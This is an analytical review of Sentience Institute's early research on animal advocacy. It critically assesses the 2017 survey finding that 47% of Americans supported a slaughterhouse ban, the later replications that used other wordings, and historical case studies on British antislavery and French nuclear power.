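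*On the longtermist case for working on farmed animals* (2021) identifies the same gap and proposes ways to fill it. Expanding the moral circle to include pigs would bring it closer to digital minds if the circle had only one dimension, but might not if it had several. The essay suggests showing some participants a video or argument about one kind of being, then asking all participants about other kinds that it didn't mention. Unlike a single survey, this kind of experiment could distinguish concern that spreads from one kind of being to another from a general tendency to be compassionate. It still wouldn't detect changes in values that happen only after a whole society has stopped farming animals.

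Jamie Harris replied for the institute that a colleague was finishing an experiment of this type, testing whether imagining the perspective of nonhuman beings changes people's attitudes and behavior towards them. However, he said that not much of the institute's work dealt specifically with such questions. It often assumed that moral circle expansion was important and studied how to achieve it. That was a sensible way to help advocates who already agreed, but it meant that almost four years after the launch, the institute had not settled the assumption that mattered most to its choice of farmed animals.

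### The later move to digital minds

The institute added artificial sentience to its research in late 2020. By 2022 digital minds were its main focus, and it was still publishing research on them in 2025. The founders had avoided the subject in 2017 because they thought it would be hard to get support, not because they thought it unimportant. Reese had said in 2018 that digital sentience probably mattered most in the long run, and that the default approach should be to work directly on whatever matters most. Studying digital minds directly also made the institute less dependent on the idea that concern for farmed animals would spread to digital minds.

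## The first research and what it found

Between June and December 2017, the institute published a summary of existing evidence, two surveys and two historical case studies. Much of this work dealt with whether animal advocates should try to change individual consumers or institutions such as governments and companies.

### The evidence summary and the researcher survey

The first publication was the *Summary of Evidence for Foundational Questions in Effective Animal Advocacy*, a web page listing the evidence on each side of the movement's main disputes. It covered whether protests work better than quieter methods, whether to ask people to go vegan or just to eat less meat, and whether welfare reforms build momentum or make people complacent. By mid-June it had more than 9,000 words, and Witwicki later called it the institute's most important contribution to the movement.

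Animal advocates disagreed about how much to focus on individual change, such as by handing out leaflets about going vegan, and how much on institutional change, such as by campaigning for a law, pressing a company to give up cages or supporting a new meat substitute. In a later guide, Sentience Institute noted that a law can bring about change before most people want it. Arguments for individual change include that diet campaigns can shift social norms and consumer demand, which companies respond to, and that some people may never switch even to cheap, convincing substitutes. The institute wanted the movement to shift many of its resources to institutional change without abandoning individual change.

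The evidence was too varied to settle these disputes by itself, so the institute asked other researchers for their views. In *Effective Animal Advocacy Researcher Survey June 2017* (2017), Reese explains that it approached the 21 people it thought had considered these questions most thoroughly. Fifteen replied, five of them anonymously. They scored each dispute from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning that both approaches were equally effective, by imagining where a single $1,000 donation would do the most good. They also rated their confidence in each answer, but weighting the scores by confidence never changed an average by more than 0.6.

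At least 80% of the researchers took the same side on three questions. They favored institutional over individual change (an average of 2.3, where 0 was the institutional end), thought welfare reforms created momentum (2.3), and wanted more messages about animals themselves (7.3). Most of the other averages were much closer to the middle. For example, researchers were evenly split between social change and food technology, and leaned only slightly against confrontation.

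Sentience Institute cautioned that such agreement showed which side seemed most compelling on current evidence, not that this side was highly likely to be right. Even that may overstate what the survey showed, because the institute chose the respondents, and Witwicki acknowledged that researchers in such a small community often base their views on each other's. Fifteen people who have read the same few studies don't provide fifteen independent judgments. The survey is decent evidence of what the field believed in 2017, but it adds little to the evidence behind those beliefs.

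### The survey of American attitudes

The institute's best-known result came from an October 2017 survey of 1,094 US adults. Ipsos, a polling company, supplied a sample that matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity and income. Participants rated statements on a six-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or chose "no opinion". In *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (2017), Reese reports that 47.4% agreed with "I support a ban on slaughterhouses", 48.9% supported a ban on factory farming, and 32.5% supported a ban on all animal farming.

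These percentages leave out everyone with no opinion. About 42% of all participants supported the slaughterhouse ban, including those who only "somewhat" agreed.

The institute had preregistered an 80% confidence range for each result. It expected 15–42% to support the slaughterhouse ban and 4–30% to support the ban on animal farming. Thirteen of the 17 results fell within their ranges, close to the expected 80%, and the other four were all higher than predicted. The support for bans therefore surprised the founders, although Witwicki believed they had already been more optimistic than the average advocate.

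One of the four underestimates is hard to reconcile with the headline result. About 97.5% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to choose, yet a ban would take away much of that choice. Animal Charity Evaluators noted the contradiction when it reviewed the survey in 2018, but added that the answers are hard to interpret because the statement combines two claims. It disclosed that Reese had worked for it and that some of its staff were friends with the institute's staff.

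Bans on slaughterhouses and factory farming also had almost equal support, which is odd because a slaughterhouse ban would end nearly all commercial meat production, while a factory farming ban would leave smaller farms alone. Many participants were probably expressing a dislike of slaughter without thinking much about the policy.

The survey had other weaknesses. Of 2,438 submissions, 46.3% failed an attention check, in which a question about donations included an instruction to select four dollars. Excluding careless answers makes sense, but the remaining respondents may have differed from the public in ways that matching the sample to the census can't correct. Everyone also saw the statements in the same order, so they had considered animal pain and factory farming before they reached the statements about bans. Reese kept the order fixed to make the survey easier to follow and admitted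 that this might have been a mistake.

Reese also drew a rather speculative conclusion from the 75.4% who said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. The institute estimated that over 99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, so most of these people must be wrong. He suggested a "psychological refuge effect", in which people justify eating animal products by assuming the animals lived well. Animal Charity Evaluators could find no source for the term and thought ignorance would explain the answers equally well.

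### Replications and different wordings

Norwood and Murray (2018), at Oklahoma State University, thought the slaughterhouse result "frankly seemed outrageous" and suspected that people didn't know what a slaughterhouse was. In *Food Demand Survey*, they put almost the same questions to their own monthly online sample of at least 1,000 people. They found 47% support, which they compared with 42% in the original.

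They then asked the supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses turn livestock into meat and that they couldn't eat meat without them. About 27% said no, and counting them as opponents reduced support to 34%. Norwood and Murray suspected that the earlier questions had made even this figure too high, but they concluded that neither a biased sample nor a flawed method had produced the institute's result.

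The think tank Rethink Priorities was less satisfied. Its paper *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* points out that people have an obvious reason to say they understood a question they have just answered, so the true share who misunderstood was probably higher than 27%. It also argues that repeating a survey shows only that the same questions get the same answers. To find out whether people really support a ban, researchers have to ask differently.

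Norwood had by then tried this with another economist, Britton. For *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?* (2022), they surveyed 2,354 people in 2019 and randomized whether statements about ideals, such as eating fewer animal products, came before or after the statements about bans. People who saw the ideals first agreed more with the bans, but the effect was small, so question order can't explain much of the 47%.

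Britton and Norwood also showed about half the participants a longer statement, "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat", with similar additions to the other two bans, and agreement fell. By a rough tally of part of the data, which Norwood couldn't confirm, about 26% agreed with the original slaughterhouse statement and 18% with the longer one. Their scale had a neutral midpoint, unlike the institute's, and 37% of those who saw the original statement took neither side. If the tally is right, much of the support in 2017 may have been weak. The longer statement is hard to interpret, though, because it combines an opinion with a personal promise. People can support a law that applies to everyone without wanting to give up meat before it passes. Similarly, researchers have found that many people vote to ban eggs from caged hens even though they buy them.

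In 2022, Rethink Priorities ran surveys that described a proposal in Congress to ban slaughterhouses, explained what slaughterhouses are and gave an argument on each side. In a survey of 700 people, 20.4% supported the ban, compared with 7.9% of those who also had to explain their answers. Both figures are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 11–35% and 4–14%. In a larger survey, all 2,698 people had to explain their answers, and 15.7% supported the ban while 67.7% opposed it.

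Reese replied that no wording is objectively correct and that this one favored opponents of the ban. The argument for the ban was that killing animals is wrong, which few meat eaters accept, while the argument against it included an assurance that current practices are humane. When the institute gave people a milder pair of arguments in 2021, average support for banning all animal farming was 4.12 on a six-point scale. Reese was right that wording matters a great deal, but a real campaign would face hostile arguments, and the Rethink Priorities survey is closer to that situation.

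Actual votes offer little evidence so far. In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses in the city, but the group behind the measure objected only to having one nearby.

The 47% figure is therefore good evidence that many Americans will agree with a short statement against slaughterhouses, but poor evidence that they would vote for a ban. The survey is more useful as a baseline for tracking attitudes, which was its main purpose. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2021) found no significant change in overall opposition to animal farming between 2017 and 2020. The institute has continued the series, and *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) provides data from 7,165 participants over six waves. Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026)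 lists a statement missing from the 2017 questionnaire, "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses". Comparing answers to the two versions can show how many people tend to agree with whatever they read.

Witwicki also concluded from the result that advocates should call for legislation more often than for changes in diet, and should make somewhat stronger demands, such as an end to factory farming. But the survey didn't test any advocacy messages. A person who agrees with a ban in a questionnaire might still find a campaign for one off-putting, and a modest demand might eventually win more support for animals.

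### British antislavery

In her study of British antislavery, published in early December, Witwicki examined why Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and what modern movements could learn from this. She had worked on it part-time for about a year and stopped when further research was mostly no longer changing its implications. Stopping then saved time but made her less likely to find evidence against conclusions she had already reached.

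Witwicki advised animal advocates to focus on institutions more than consumers, and to run a major campaign for a law that the public would accept more readily than abolition but that would still greatly shrink the industry. The obvious model is the 1807 act, which ended the slave trade but not slavery. She also recommended telling a few memorable stories about individual victims and presenting welfare reforms as steps towards abolition.

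She thought it important that the industry eventually fail to carry out agreeable reforms, so that the public would see it as incapable of reform. If she was right, the reforms that do the most for animals now could make abolition harder by making the industry look capable of improvement. Most researchers in the June survey thought reforms built momentum, but the mechanism she described depends on some reforms failing.

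The argument against consumer campaigns relies partly on the boycott of sugar and rum from the West Indies. Witwicki told Vice that the boycott reached only 4 to 6 percent of the population, mostly women, who couldn't participate in politics. In her view, it was symbolic and attracted attention, but a movement for political change ended slavery. Reese compared the boycott to vegetarianism, which he said had reached 5 to 10 percent of Americans, and called it "virtually unprecedented" for a movement to succeed by focusing on individual consumers.

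The boycott's small reach suggests that it came nowhere near ending slavery by reducing demand, but it may still have helped the political campaign. Refusing sugar gave people without a vote a way to take part, and some may have gone on to collect signatures or persuade their neighbors. Because the same movement used both tactics, there is no way to tell from its history how the campaign for legislation would have done alone. The institute later allowed for some of this by recommending boycotts that put pressure on a particular company or government.

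The comparison with animals also has limits. Parliament could free enslaved people without asking voters to give up sugar, but a ban on animal farming would take away foods that most voters eat every day. Enslaved and formerly enslaved people also campaigned for themselves, which animals can't do. Advocates might therefore need to change many more diets, or wait for better substitutes, before legislation has much chance of passing.

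Sentience Institute reported in 2020 that many countries had abolished the death penalty while most of their citizens still supported it, so legislators sometimes act before most of the public agrees. But abolishing the death penalty requires almost nothing of the average voter, so it is weak evidence that legislators would ban meat the same way.

### French nuclear power

The other case study was about cultured meat, which the institute then called "clean meat". J. Mohorčich used the rise of nuclear power in France to examine how governments, industries and the news media adopt a new technology, whereas most research on cultured meat's prospects had looked at whether consumers would buy it. The study appeared in late November, less than two months after Mohorčich joined the institute.

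France turned to nuclear power after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The study concluded from this that making an older product harder to supply, such as through burdensome regulation, can greatly help its replacement. It also found that centralized development can help a technology meant to serve the public, and that opinion about a new technology often becomes fixed as very good or very bad. Technical assurances about safety can backfire, perhaps because they make the fear seem reasonable. Reese gave Vice an American example in which a report tried to reassure people that few would die in a nuclear accident, but news outlets emphasized that an accident could happen and kill people.

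This is hard to apply to food, mainly because electricity from a nuclear plant is identical to electricity from coal by the time it reaches a home. The French government could change the source without asking households to do anything differently. Cultured meat has to taste right, and people can refuse it at every meal, so consumer acceptance matters much more than it did for nuclear power. The study is more useful on regulation and media coverage, where the two technologies have more in common.

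The institute's examples are also in some tension. In France, the government led and the public followed. But Reese told Vice that genetically modified food had failed, to the extent it had, because companies developed it behind closed doors, and he praised cultured meat companies for their openness. Both lessons could be true if people trust governments more than companies, but two or three cases are too few to establish that.

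This is a general problem with the case studies. Both of those finished in 2017 covered successes, and a tactic that appears in successful campaigns may appear just as often in failures. To show that legislation works better than consumer campaigns, the institute would also need to study movements that lobbied and failed, and movements that changed consumer behavior and succeeded. It chose a less successful technology, genetically modified food, for its next study, and later examined the American movements against abortion and the death penalty. More cases help, but researchers still have to decide which movements to study and which of their many features mattered. *Institutional Change and the Limitations of Consumer Activism*, a paper in *Palgrave Communications*, expanded on the institute's view of consumer campaigns.

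Witwicki also acknowledged that both studies had mostly confirmed what the founders already believed. She worried "somewhat" that such results were less valuable than surprising ones, but argued that confirmation still improves estimates of how well each strategy works. That is true when a study could easily have come out the other way, but it is less convincing when someone who already favors institutional change has to interpret an ambiguous history.

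### The missing trials and Reese's book

When it launched, Sentience Institute said that advocates could be guided by randomized controlled trials, literature reviews on subjects such as voter turnout and anti-smoking campaigns, and case studies of social movements. By December it had finished only one such project, the antislavery case study. It had run no trials, and the literature reviews were possible projects for 2018.

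Reese told Vice that nobody can run a randomized trial on two societies to see which strategy expands the moral circle. That is a good reason to study history, but it doesn't apply to messages, which researchers can test on individuals fairly easily. A trial would have been a much better test of the institute's advice about stronger demands than another case study. The researchers in the June survey might not have objected to the delay, since they rated the movement's existing trials slightly less useful than its evidence from social movements (4.8 and 5.9 out of 10).

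The institute also had very little staff time. After the launch, Reese, one of its two founding researchers, worked mainly on finishing the manuscript of *The End of Animal Farming*, which left less time for original experiments. Beacon Press published the book in November 2018. It draws mostly on existing research and argues that cheap products that closely imitate meat, dairy and eggs will change the food industry more than niche products for vegetarians and vegans. The founders hoped the book would bring the field's findings to a wider audience and persuade people to see animal farming as an institutional problem.

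### Evidence of influence

The founders had decided at the outset what they would do if the research made no difference. Witwicki wrote that if the institute couldn't produce insights that significantly changed advocates' decisions, it "may pivot" to other ways of building the movement. She suggested recruiting and training young advocates, with a short introductory book and a job board as possible projects. This was a fairly weak commitment because it set no deadline, didn't define a significant change and left the founders to judge their own success.

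Witwicki reported that some advocates had said the research changed their views, and she hoped to formally survey its impact in December or January. No results seem to have appeared. Another possible measure of impact is the share of resources that the largest US farmed animal groups spent on policy and law, which was only 7% in 2016. This share should have risen if the institute was persuading them, although other causes could have raised it too.

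The attitudes survey reached people who influence strategy. The charities Mercy For Animals and the Good Food Institute wrote about it on their blogs, and University of Illinois Extension (2018), which advises farmers, reported the Oklahoma results. Witwicki had hoped for more mainstream press coverage. Rethink Priorities lists several writers who later used the findings. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy thought they might indicate broad support for reform, the research group Animal Ask said they could justify bold ballot initiatives if accurate, and Tobias Baumann cited them in favor of institutional messages. These examples don't show that any group changed its plans, but they are better evidence of influence than private feedback.

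It also shows a flaw in the founders' test, which measured whether decisions changed but not whether they improved. If the 47% figure had led advocates to campaign for a ban on slaughterhouses, the institute would have passed, even if two-thirds of voters turned out to oppose the ban.
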